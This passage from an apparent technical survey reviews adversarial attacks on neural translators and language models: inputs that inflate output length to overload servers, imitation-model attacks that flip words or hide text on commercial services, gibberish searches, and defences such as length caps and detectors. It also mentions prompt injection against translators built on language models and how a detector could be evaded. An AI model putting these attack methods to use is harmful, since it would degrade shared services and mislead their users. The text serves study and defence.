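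- A **structure change** uses suggestions from the language model BERT and requires the new sentence to have the same grammatical structure as the original. For example, it may replace "know" with "remember".

For character changes, the gradient only chooses the word. After that, the attack tries every insertion and looks at the length of the output.

The rule for token changes, as printed in both papers, seems to have the wrong sign. With $e$ as the current token's embedding, $e'$ as a candidate's and $g$ as the gradient of $f$, the attack selects

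$$\arg\max_{e'}\;(e'-e)\cdot g$$

This is the token expected to raise $f$ the most, which would make EOS more probable. To lower $f$, the attack should select the minimum.

This may only be an error in the write-up. The attack's public code, in SeekingDream's repository *NMTSloth*, would show which sign the experiments used. If they used the printed one, the reported lengths would be due more to the choice of position and the final test than to the gradient's ranking of replacements.

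### What one change can do

For each translation model, *LLMEffiChecker* started from 1,000 sentences. The table shows the percentage increase in decoding steps after one token change. The last column shows the effect of random spelling errors. U-DL translates from English to Portuguese, MarianMT from English to Chinese, and FairSeq, a Facebook model, from English to German.

| Model | Cap | Average increase | Largest increase | Random errors, average |
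|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 2,698% | 12,700% | 19% |
| U-DL | 200 | 604% | 4,900% | 0% |
| T5 | 200 | 307% | 1,817% | 2% |
| MarianMT | 512 | 232% | 3,557% | 3% |
| FairSeq | 200 | 34% | 770% | 0% |
| AllenAI | 200 | 25% | 173% | 0% |

More changes lengthened the output further, but each one usually added less than the one before. On the Helsinki model, the average increase was 3,735% after two token changes and 3,918% after three. Structure changes, which keep the sentence grammatical, had a smaller effect on most models. One structure change lengthened the output by 142% on the Helsinki model and 78% on T5.

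These results are much stronger than the 10% success rate of Wang and colleagues. The comparison is not exact because the models differ, but *NMTSloth* also has the advantage of testing real sentences throughout. Its success on the Helsinki model shows that changing one token in an ordinary sentence can produce an overlong output.

An attacker who wants to overload a server can send any text, so they do not have to limit themselves to small edits. Small edits matter more if the service filters out nonsense, or if the attacker can alter only part of a text that someone else submits.

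Chen and colleagues argue that a user's typing error could have the same effect as the attack, but their own comparison makes this look rare. Random spelling errors lengthened translations by 19% on the Helsinki model and by at most 3% on the others, because the errors weren't chosen for their effect on length.

That selection also makes the comparison with earlier attacks uninformative. Seq2Sick, for instance, raised the Helsinki model's steps by only 4%, but it is designed to change words, not to lengthen the output. Neither paper reports a fairer test, which would be to make random changes, translate each altered sentence and keep the longest result, using as many trials as *NMTSloth*.

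The papers count an attack as successful if it raises the number of steps by at least $\lambda$ times a measure of how much output length normally varies among inputs of the same length. With $\lambda=3$, the success rate averaged 68.9% for *NMTSloth* and 72.32% for the extended version. The papers justify this threshold by the rule that 99.73% of normally distributed values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. But the formula uses the mean squared error, which is measured in squared tokens. If the standard deviation is four tokens, the rule gives a threshold of 12 tokens, while the formula gives 48. If the experiments followed the formula, the test was stricter than intended.

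### Why some models barely slow down

The cap is one reason the results vary widely. Decoding can't continue past it, so translations can grow more under a cap of 512 tokens than under a cap of 200. The Helsinki model's largest increase, 12,700%, corresponds to a four-token translation growing to 512 tokens.

T5's actual output limit may have been even lower than its listed cap. Its largest increases, including 1,817% and 945%, are consistent with translations growing from 6 and 11 tokens to exactly 115. If T5 stopped at 115 tokens, the Helsinki model could produce outputs about 4.5 times as long, which would explain a good part of the ninefold difference between their averages.

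The cap does not explain the other differences. MarianMT has the same cap and vocabulary size as the Helsinki model, but its average increase was less than a tenth as large. FairSeq and U-DL have the same cap as each other, but their average increases were 34% and 604%. The two most resistant models, FairSeq and AllenAI, both translate from English to German and have vocabularies of 42,024 tokens. This hints that training data or tokenisation affects resistance, but six models are too few to separate the possible causes.

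A high average can also come from a few translations that run to the cap while the rest hardly change. Once a decoder starts repeating itself, as in the examples from Wang and colleagues, it may continue until it reaches the cap. FairSeq's largest increase, 770%, is consistent with a translation that grew from 23 tokens to the cap of 200. If about one sentence in 23 had grown that much and the rest had stayed the same, the average increase would be 34%. An attacker who has found one such sentence can send it repeatedly, so the largest increase matters more than the average for an attack on a server.

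Some of the apparent robustness may also come from a weak search, as with Seq2Sick. On AllenAI, the gradient attack lengthened a translation by at most 173% by changing one token, but the version without gradients reached 1,233%, enough to take a 15-token translation to the cap.

The decoding method made less difference. The attack worked slightly better with a beam of one than with beams of two to five. With random sampling it worked slightly better at a temperature of 0.1 than at higher temperatures, but it lengthened outputs substantially in every setting.

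### The same attack without gradients

The gradient-free version of *LLMEffiChecker* uses a method based on causal inference to choose the critical token, then proposes and tests changes as before. The table compares the average increase in steps after one change, with the figure for the gradient attack first in each pair and the figure for the gradient-free version second.

| Model | Character | Token | Structure |
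|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 564% / 908% | 2,698% / 2,557% | 142% / 200% |
| U-DL | 258% / 489% | 604% / 503% | 407% / 467% |
| T5 | 169% / 232% | 307% / 319% | 78% / 252% |
| MarianMT | 54% / 66% | 232% / 223% | 43% / 42% |
| FairSeq | 23% / 33% | 34% / 42% | 19% / 19% |
| AllenAI | 35% / 32% | 25% / 71% | 66% / 66% |

The version without gradients did better in 11 of the 18 comparisons, and several of the others were nearly equal. For character changes, it did better on every model except AllenAI. An attacker therefore does not need the weights to lengthen these models' outputs, as long as the service allows enough trial translations.

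Gradients helped most with token changes, where the attacker must choose from the whole vocabulary. On U-DL, they raised the average increase from 503% to 604%. The relative gain was larger on two models for other tasks, from 242% to 369% on LaMini-GPT, which completes sentences, and from 118% to 182% on CodeGen, which writes programs. Both models have only a decoder, so the prompt and the output pass through the same network. But on Flan-T5, another model that completes sentences, the attack without gradients did slightly better.

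Using gradients also had a mixed effect on search time. On average across all nine models, finding a one-token change took 16 seconds with gradients and 22 without, while finding a one-character change took 17 seconds with gradients and 10 without.

The results are similar partly because both versions keep the altered sentence with the longest measured output. Selecting by output length can make up for a poor choice of critical token if enough of the candidates produce long outputs. The missing test of random changes would also show whether either way of choosing the token is much better than chance.

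The version without gradients can also target models whose weights are secret. On 500 unfinished passages from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, one token change increased the number of tokens GPT-3.5 produced by 177% on average. A structure change increased it by 91% and a character change by 26%. If GPT-3.5 sampled its answers at random, some of this increase may be due to chance, because the longest of many random answers is longer than average even when the edits have no effect.

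### Limiting the output

The simplest defence is a lower cap on output length, but Chen and colleagues reject it because translations vary so much in length. In a large collection of United Nations documents, they found that half of the Russian translations from Chinese were at least 42 units long and a tenth were at least 90, so a cap of 42 would cut off about half of the translations.

This rules out a very low cap, but not a moderate one. The longest translation in the five language pairs listed had 180 units. If these units are the model's tokens, a cap of 200 would have left all these translations intact and reduced the Helsinki model's worst case from 512 steps to 200. If they are whole words, the cap would have to be higher, because a tokenizer often splits words into several pieces. Services that translate whole paragraphs in one request would also need a higher cap.

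Capping the length of the translation relative to the source would limit short inputs much more tightly. In the French–English documents, translations were typically 1.10 times as long as the source and at most 3.00 times as long. With a cap of three times the source length, a ten-token sentence could produce at most 30 tokens instead of 512. An attack could then make a typical sentence take only about 2.7 times as much computation. The attacker could still send longer texts, but ordinary limits on input size would apply.

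The right ratio depends on the language pair. From Chinese to Russian, the typical ratio was 2.25 and the highest was 13.75. A cap high enough for every sentence would allow a ten-token source to produce 137 tokens. A ratio of 5 covers 90% of these translations but would cut off some of the rest. Adding a fixed cap to the relative one would prevent long sources from producing excessive outputs.

Hugging Face's software can also limit running time directly, but none of the files in the 2022 survey used this option. The researchers attribute this to hardware differences, since the same time limit could cut off a translation on one machine that would finish on another.

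In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish limits on how much work a compute-heavy step receives from limits on how much of its output is passed on. In translation, a cap saves computation only if it stops the decoder, because by the time the finished text can be shortened, the decoder has already run. They also warn that caps can make a service less useful and treat some users unfairly, such as those whose languages need more tokens to express the same content.

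### Detecting attacks before decoding

*LLMEffiChecker* proposes a detector that rejects suspicious inputs early. It uses a support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between normal and attacked inputs. The classifier's input is the model's hidden representation of the text, which the model has to compute anyway. For each kind of change, the researchers used 1,000 normal and 1,000 attacked inputs, 80% for training and the rest for testing.

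The detector's accuracy was close to 100% in most tests, and its lowest was 83.65%. It added at most 1% overhead when processing normal sentences. That small overhead is worthwhile for a server if the detector also works on attacks it has not seen.

The tests do not show that the detector catches attacks made by other methods, because the training and test attacks came from the same method. They also do not include an attacker who knows about the detector. Someone with the weights could add the detector's score to the loss and search for a sentence that prolongs the translation while appearing normal to the detector.

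The detector may also be recognising the edit rather than the long output. It classified every FairSeq test sentence correctly for the structure changes found without gradients, even though these changes had lengthened translations by only 19% on average. Many of the attacked sentences probably had translations of nearly normal length, and rejecting those would save little work. The researchers could have checked what the detector recognises by testing it on edited sentences whose translations stayed short.

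Half of the test inputs were attacks, whereas most requests to a real service are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches every attack but wrongly rejects 1% of normal requests, it would reject about ten normal requests for every attack. A service could reduce the harm by giving flagged inputs a lower cap instead of refusing them.

### From translators to shared language models

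Attackers have more room to lengthen the output of language models, because these models routinely produce longer outputs than translation models do. The gradient attack by Dong and colleagues exploited this, and Gu and colleagues describe other attacks with the same goal. Some use images that make a model write an unusually long response. Others target models that reason in writing before they answer, and in one reported case a single harmless-looking prompt led to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Attackers who can tamper with the stored weights can also flip bits that affect when the model produces EOS.

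A conventional denial-of-service attack overwhelms a server with many requests or very large ones, and operators respond by limiting both. The attacks in the survey make the server do more work per request, so a request of ordinary size can get past those limits. Whether a longer output causes real trouble depends on the whole system. Gu and colleagues list factors such as its spare capacity, whether delays accumulate and what happens when a result is late.

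Changing one token made the Helsinki model's translations about 28 times as long on average. If 1% of a service's requests had this effect, the total number of decoding steps would rise by 27%. A server with a third of its capacity free could handle that, but on one that was already nearly full, the queue would keep growing. With the average increase for T5, the total would rise by only about 3%, and with FairSeq's, by about 0.3%.

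Servers often process several requests together in a batch, so the delay can spread to other users. If a server returns nothing until the longest translation in the batch is finished, one 512-token output delays ordinary 20-token translations by 492 steps. If it returns each translation when it finishes and starts another in its place, the attack mainly occupies one slot in the batch for as long as about 25 ordinary translations would.

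Long outputs also take up memory. To avoid repeating calculations, language models store intermediate values for all earlier tokens in a key–value cache, which grows with every new token. Gu and colleagues point out that requests share the capacity for this cache, so an attack also affects other users. A limit on each user's total output would help, because an attacker could send many requests that each stay within a per-request cap.

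## Attacks on commercial translators whose weights are secret

In 2020, Wallace and colleagues trained models to imitate the English–German services of Google, Bing and Systran, whose weights are secret. They used the imitations' gradients to find sentences that fooled them, then sent those sentences to the real services. In the two attacks they tested on all three services, between 11% and 23% of the sentences that fooled an imitation also fooled the service it imitated. These results describe the services as they were in April 2020.

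### How close the imitations came

Wallace and colleagues first imitated a German–English Transformer of their own, so that they could vary how much the imitator had in common with the original. The original scored 34.6 BLEU on TED talks. The last column gives the BLEU score between the imitator's outputs and the original's.

| Imitation model | BLEU on TED talks | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
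| Same architecture and sentences | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| Same architecture, other sentences | 33.9 | 67.7 |
| Other architecture, same sentences | 34.2 | 66.2 |
| Other architecture and sentences | 33.8 | 63.2 |

Two Transformers trained on the same human translations, but from different random starting points, had an agreement of 62.1. Even the imitator that had least in common with the original had a slightly higher agreement with it.

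The imitations of commercial translators also scored close to the originals, within 0.6 BLEU on a standard news test and within 0.9 on TED talks. For Nepali–English, Google scored 22.1 and its imitation 22.0. The researchers estimated that the English–German translations needed for training would cost between $10 and about $12,800, depending on how an attacker obtained them.

The imitations even copied some of the original systems' mistakes. In a sentence about photons, Systran translated "boson" as "Sohn" (son), and so did its imitation. Bing left "messenger" in English, and its imitation did the same.

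An attacker benefits more from a copy that makes the same mistakes as the commercial system than from one that translates equally well. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), a paper on preventing such copies, cites an earlier distinction between accuracy, or matching a system on natural inputs, and fidelity, or matching it even on adversarial ones. BLEU scores on news text measure only accuracy in this sense.

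### Four attacks and their losses

All four attacks rank token swaps by the first-order estimate and test the best ones on the imitation model. They differ in their starting text, the tokens they may change and the loss.

**Flipping one output word.** The attacker picks a word in the translation and a wrong word $t$ to put in its place. If the original word is at position $k$ of the output $y$, the loss is

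$$L_{\text{flip}}=-\log p(t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1},x')$$

where $x'$ is the edited source. The search stops when the imitation outputs $t$. In one example, the source was "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!" Changing 100 to 102 made Google write "22°C" in the German translation. That is a comfortable room temperature, so a German reader would not understand why the writer needed help.

For the measured tests, Wallace and colleagues chose a random output word that had an antonym in a German dictionary database, and tried to replace it with the antonym. They barred the antonym and its listed synonyms, in English and German, from the source. Otherwise, an attack meant to change "heiß" (hot) to "kalt" (cold) could succeed by putting "cold" in the English sentence, which the translator would correctly render as "kalt". The rule does not exclude every such case, since an unlisted related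 word, perhaps "wintry", could have the same effect.

**Nonsense with a malicious translation.** This attack starts from a sentence that already has the translation the attacker wants, such as "I will kill you". The attacker records the imitation's output $y$ and then replaces source tokens while keeping that output fixed, using the loss

$$L_{\text{nonsense}}=J(x',y)$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy. The search stops just before the translation changes. It is therefore an invariance attack, like the one by Chaturvedi and colleagues, but with a threat as its starting point. The search does not have to discover how to get a threat out of random text.

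Because anyone can get a threatening translation by typing a threat, the attack is useful only if the source no longer looks like a threat, for example to get past a filter on English text. The published examples are not very convincing on this point. Google translated "miei llll going ro tobobombier the Land" as "Ich werde das Land bombardieren" (I will bomb the country), but an English reader can still make out "going", "bomb" and "the Land". Wallace and colleagues suggest that a language model could detect such ungrammatical sources.

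**A phrase that spoils any translation.** The other two attacks look for a single phrase $\tau$ that works when added to the end of many different sentences. For a batch of $B$ sentences $x_b$ with original translations $y_b$, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{spoil}}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}J(x_b\,\|\,\tau,\;y_b)$$

where $\|$ joins two pieces of text. The minus sign means that the search makes the original translations less probable. Only the phrase can change, and it starts as seven random tokens.

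Averaging over a batch favours tokens that work on most sentences. Suppose one candidate has estimated changes in loss of −3 and +2 on two sentences, and another has −1 on both. The averages are −0.5 and −1, so the search picks the second candidate, although the first would do more damage to one sentence.

The phrase used against Systran was "Siehe", German for "see", repeated seven times. With this phrase added, Systran translated the English sentence "I heard machine translation is now superhuman" into German text about manuscripts coming to the foreground.

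**A phrase that makes the following text disappear.** Reversing the sign gives the loss for the last attack:

$$L_{\text{drop}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}J(x_b\,\|\,\tau,\;y_b)$$

The search now looks for a phrase that leaves the original translation unchanged, including its final end-of-sentence (EOS) token. NMT-Obfuscator later used the same idea with a single inserted word. The loss as described does not include any text after the phrase, but the decoder often stopped before translating that text too.

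The phrase used against Bing began with "kostenfrei übrigens categories", followed by some fragments. In one test, the phrase came between a sentence about Donald Trump's birth and the words "the secret code is HX532". Bing's translation ended after the sentence about Trump's birth, leaving out the code.

### How many attacks reached the real services

Wallace and colleagues tested the flips and the nonsense attack on 200 news sentences. The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the imitation that also succeeded on the real service.

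| Attack | Service imitated | Success on imitation | Source tokens changed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22.0% |
| Flip | Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12.0% |
| Flip | Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| Nonsense | Google | 88.0% | 34.3% | 17.5% |
| Nonsense | Bing | 90.5% | 29.2% | 14.5% |
| Nonsense | Systran | 91.0% | 37.4% | 11.0% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an attack on a given sentence succeeds. For flips, this was 19% on Google, 10% on Bing and 18% on Systran. An attacker who needs one particular sentence mistranslated will therefore usually fail, but one who can choose among many sentences will succeed after five to ten attempts on average.

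The later attacks transferred from Marian to mBART50 had higher success rates, but they counted any sufficiently bad translation as a success and made extra queries to the target model. A flip has to produce one chosen word on a system that was not used in the search, so a 22% success rate is a stronger result than the comparison suggests.

The nonsense figures are weaker evidence. The 200 sentences were ordinary news, so the test did not measure how often the attack produced malicious output. It counted a success when the attack changed the source without changing the translation. On average, about two-thirds of the source tokens stayed the same, so some successes may have left the sentence readable.

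To find out whether imitation was necessary, the researchers also attacked an ordinary Transformer trained on public human translations of the same English sentences that the imitations had learned from. The main difference was who had translated them. Attacks on this model transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which the researchers describe as about half the rate for the imitation. They do not say which attack this was, but "about half" fits the imitation's rate for the nonsense attack (17.5%) better than its rate for the flips (22.0%).

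Imitating Google roughly doubled the transfer rate, from 8.8% to 17.5%, so an attacker needs about six examples for each success instead of about 11. Someone who wants only a few bad translations could skip the imitation and use a public model.

The two phrases had much larger effects, though the researchers tested each on only one service because they had to check the results by hand. With "Siehe" added seven times, Systran's translations scored 5.46 BLEU against its earlier translations of the same sentences. Adding two different strings of seven random tokens instead gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8.

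Those two scores probably overstate the damage from random tokens, so the real gap between "Siehe" and random tokens may be even larger than they suggest. If the earlier translation is the reference, as Wallace and colleagues describe, extra words at the end lower the share of words that match. Adding seven unmatched words to an unchanged 27-word translation would give a score of about 78, although Wallace and colleagues say such a translation would still score 100 because they left out BLEU's penalty for short outputs.

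A better comparison would have been another German word repeated seven times. Repetition and a switch of language can each confuse a translator, so a comparison with random tokens does not show how much of the effect came from the choice of word.

Bing dropped both the added phrase and the text after it in 76 of 100 cases, counting cases where it left only punctuation. The cases combined ten opening sentences with ten hidden messages, such as "the leaders meet tomorrow", so they are less varied than 100 separate texts. The researchers report no control for this attack, so it is unclear how often Bing would have dropped a message after seven random tokens.

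### Misleading the imitator

Wallace and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the three companies and proposed a defence. The service sometimes replaces its best translation $y$ with another, $\tilde y$, that is nearly as good but misdirects the training of a model built to imitate the service.

An imitator with weights $\theta$ learns from the gradient of its loss with respect to those weights. The two translations give the gradients

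$$g=\nabla_\theta J(x,y),\qquad \tilde g=\nabla_\theta J(x,\tilde y)$$

and the defender chooses the $\tilde y$ with the lowest cosine between $g$ and $\tilde g$. If the cosine is 1, training on either translation moves the weights in the same direction. At 0, a step towards $\tilde y$ does not, to a first approximation, bring the imitator any closer to $y$.

The defender does not know the imitator's weights, so it uses ten saved versions of its own Transformer as stand-ins. For each sentence, it proceeds as follows:

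1. It generates 100 alternative translations, 20 from each of five decoding methods.
2. It discards those whose BLEU score against the original translation is below a threshold of 90, 80 or 70.
3. It computes the gradients for the rest and picks the translation with the lowest cosine.
4. If no candidate passes the threshold, or the difference in direction is smaller than average, it returns the original translation.

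The service still returned the original translation between 62% and 73% of the time, depending on the threshold.

The researchers tested the defence on their own German–English models, using an imitation model with the same architecture and training sentences as the original. The table shows how often nonsense attacks that worked on the imitation also worked on the original.

| Threshold | Agreement between the models | Transfer |
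|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

Some attacks transfer between any two similar models. For two Transformers trained on separate halves of the data, the transfer rate was 11.5%. If that is the baseline without imitation, imitation added 26.5 points, and the defence's strongest setting removed 11 of them, or about 40%. The baseline is only a rough estimate, because each of the two models had half as much data as the imitator and shared no sentences with the other. Models trained separately on the full data might share more weaknesses, in which case the defence would have removed a larger part of what imitation added.

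Even without a defence, 62% of the attacks failed to transfer to a model with the same architecture and training sentences. This is a reference point for the commercial results, where the attacker did not know the architecture or the training sentences.

The defence also makes translations worse for honest users. In one setting, the service's own score fell from 34.6 to 33.8 BLEU, while the imitator's fell from 34.5 to 32.7. BLEU does not guarantee that the alternatives keep the meaning. One candidate changed "other places in the country had similar rooms" to "another place in the country had similar rooms".

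The amount of computation is also high. A service that normally produces one translation would have to produce 100 more and compute gradients on ten models for each one that passes the threshold, which could take up to 1,000 backward passes per sentence. The service can do much of this in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the total computation.

The test did not include an imitator who knew about the defence. The defence also would not stop an attacker who uses a public model, since that attacker does not train on the service's outputs.

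Later research on defences against copying has focused on large language models. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates defences that alter a model's output to make it less useful for training, and distinguishes them from watermarks, which only help to identify a copy afterwards. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) found critical limitations in the existing methods.

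### Searching for nonsense without gradients

An attacker can also query a service directly, without building an imitation of it. In *Translate your gibberish*, Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023) searched for seven-letter Russian strings that are not words but that Google, DeepL or Yandex would translate into real English. There are about 43 billion possible seven-letter strings, and the search used 1,000 translations per service.

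Let $T(w)$ be the translation of string $w$, and let $s$ be perplexity according to GPT-2. The search minimises

$$P(w)=s(T(w))-s(w)+\text{penalty}$$

The loss is low when the translation looks like normal English and the source looks like gibberish. The penalty excludes translations that are very short or contain symbols other than letters. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English text, so it is a weak test of whether a Russian string resembles a word.

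The optimiser, PROTES, keeps a probability distribution over all possible strings. It draws 50 strings, has the service translate them, adjusts the distribution to make the five best more probable, and then draws another 50. The attacker needs only the translated text, not scores or gradients from the translator.

DeepL translated "быелръъ" as "formerly" and another string as an English obscenity. Google translated "ъувщжёь" as "Knight". Of the 33 best strings for Google, 11 came out as "Kommersant", and all 11 begin with "ъ", the letter that the Russian newspaper Kommersant uses as its emblem. Google's model appears to have learned this association from its training data.

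Many of the other results are less strange. Only 13 of the 33 best strings for DeepL produced English words or phrases. DeepL transliterated most of the rest, turning "зсзгвлэ" into "ssgvle", for example, which is a sensible way to treat an unknown word. Some of the strings also look like misspellings. Yandex translated "онуьлйц" as "online", which is "онлайн" in Russian.

The optimiser may not have been essential either. DeepL translated one of the first 50 strings as "Feelings", and those strings were drawn before the optimiser had received any feedback. Chertkov and colleagues did not compare their search with 1,000 random strings.

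They then combined the strings into longer texts. Yandex turned seven of them into a sentence that began "The power of the heart is now being felt". Given 49 strings, DeepL produced long English passages that it could not translate back into Russian. One came back as a short phrase about former employees of the company and another as empty text. They found these failed back-translations only on DeepL.

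This attack gives much less control than the one from 2020. The attacker cannot choose what the English will say, and the method does not start from a meaningful sentence that someone wants translated. However, 1,000 queries are far fewer than the roughly 4.5 million sentences used for each English–German imitation, although the attacker only has to build the imitation once and can then search on it as often as they like without further queries. Attacks that lengthen the translation also worked about as well without gradients, but those attacks used measured output lengths as a guide.

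Such findings can also go out of date quickly. Chertkov and colleagues obtained the Google results with an older browser that loaded an older version of the translator, and newer browsers did not fully reproduce them.

### Commercial translators after the change to language models

No one appears to have repeated the 2020 imitation experiment on current commercial translators. In the nearest equivalent, *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), Wang, Liang and colleagues attacked Google, Ali and Baidu Translate. Their method, TDOA, also uses a substitute model, but a simple classifier rather than a full translator. In its general form, TDOA sends the target 50 texts, sorts the texts and outputs into a few groups by meaning, and trains the classifier to predict the group. It then edits the words that most affect the classifier's prediction and sends the edited text to the target.

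The table shows the share of its BLEU score that each service lost on English–French. The last column gives the average similarity between the original and edited source texts. PROTES refers here to an adaptation of the 2023 search.

| Attack | Google | Ali | Baidu | Queries per sentence | Source similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDOA, best of five | 27% | 49% | 46% | 5 | 0.87–0.88 |
| *TransFool* | 21% | 24% | 23% | 11–18 | 0.81–0.83 |
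| PROTES | 20% | 38% | 36% | 35–46 | 0.68–0.69 |

Google was the most resistant of the three, and a similar difference appeared for English–Chinese. The attacks aimed only to make the translation worse, so the results do not show whether an attacker could still change a chosen word or hide a sentence. Some of the drop in BLEU may come from correct translations of edited sentences, and the comparison does not include random edits.

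Three months after that paper appeared, Google began using Gemini, its large language model, for text translation, as Yao (2025) announced on 12 December 2025 in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*. The rollout began in the United States and India, for about 20 languages (Jetstream, *Google Translate Integrates Gemini in the US and India*). In September 2026, the Android app in Japan still let users choose the older "classic" model instead of the "advanced" Gemini one (石井, 2026, *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*).

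Translators based on language models also have a new weakness in that they sometimes follow instructions in the source text instead of translating them. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024) found this in several systems, and Android Authority reported it in Google Translate.

Some evidence suggests that gradients from one model can help an attacker against a closed language model. Kalikman and colleagues used a separate difficulty predictor to rewrite English sentences, then tested the results on three translators. Average xCOMET quality scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell by 0.13 for the open model NLLB, 0.09 for Google's open model TranslateGemma and 0.11 for the closed Gemini 3 Flash. The most capable systems were affected almost as much as the weakest.

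People also rated those sentences less grammatical, giving them an average of 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.0 for the originals. The average rating for NLLB's translations fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the method can freely change the meaning of the source, the results do not show that small edits would produce a chosen error in Gemini.

### Open-weight translators

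An attacker doesn't need to build an imitation of models such as NLLB, TranslateGemma and the Helsinki translators, because anyone can download their weights. White-box access is therefore a realistic assumption for any product that runs one of these models unchanged. The attacker can also search for adversarial inputs without sending queries that the service might notice or limit.

Researchers have so far used query access mainly to build harder tests for translators. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite English sentences so that NLLB or a Helsinki model would translate them badly into Italian. They scored the rewrites by running the translators repeatedly, without computing gradients through them.

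The results show that weaknesses found in one open model can carry over to another. NLLB's translations of the original text scored 0.63 on COMET. Rewrites trained against NLLB itself lowered this to 0.54, and those trained only against the Helsinki model lowered it to 0.55. The Helsinki model's own score fell from 0.62 to 0.50 with either set of rewrites. Access to the particular translator made almost no difference to this kind of general damage. However, the rewrites did not have to stay very close to the original meaning, and the training used the same type of score as the test.

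Kalikman and colleagues point out that their method could use any differentiable measure of difficulty, including an open translator combined with a model that scores its output, so a gradient attack on an open translator would be a small extension of this work. One of their examples also resembles the phrase that made Bing drop text, because after their edits NLLB left out a whole sentence that it had translated correctly before.

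*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* reports that audio perturbations made using gradients from Seamless, an open speech translation system, also worked on models outside the Seamless family.

Commercial services built on open models could be easier to attack than the services of 2020. If a company adapts an open translator and keeps the new weights secret, the public version is probably a closer substitute for the secret model than an imitation trained from scratch. The same could be true if a company releases a model trained on the outputs of its closed one. Researchers do not appear to have measured how well translation attacks transfer in either case.
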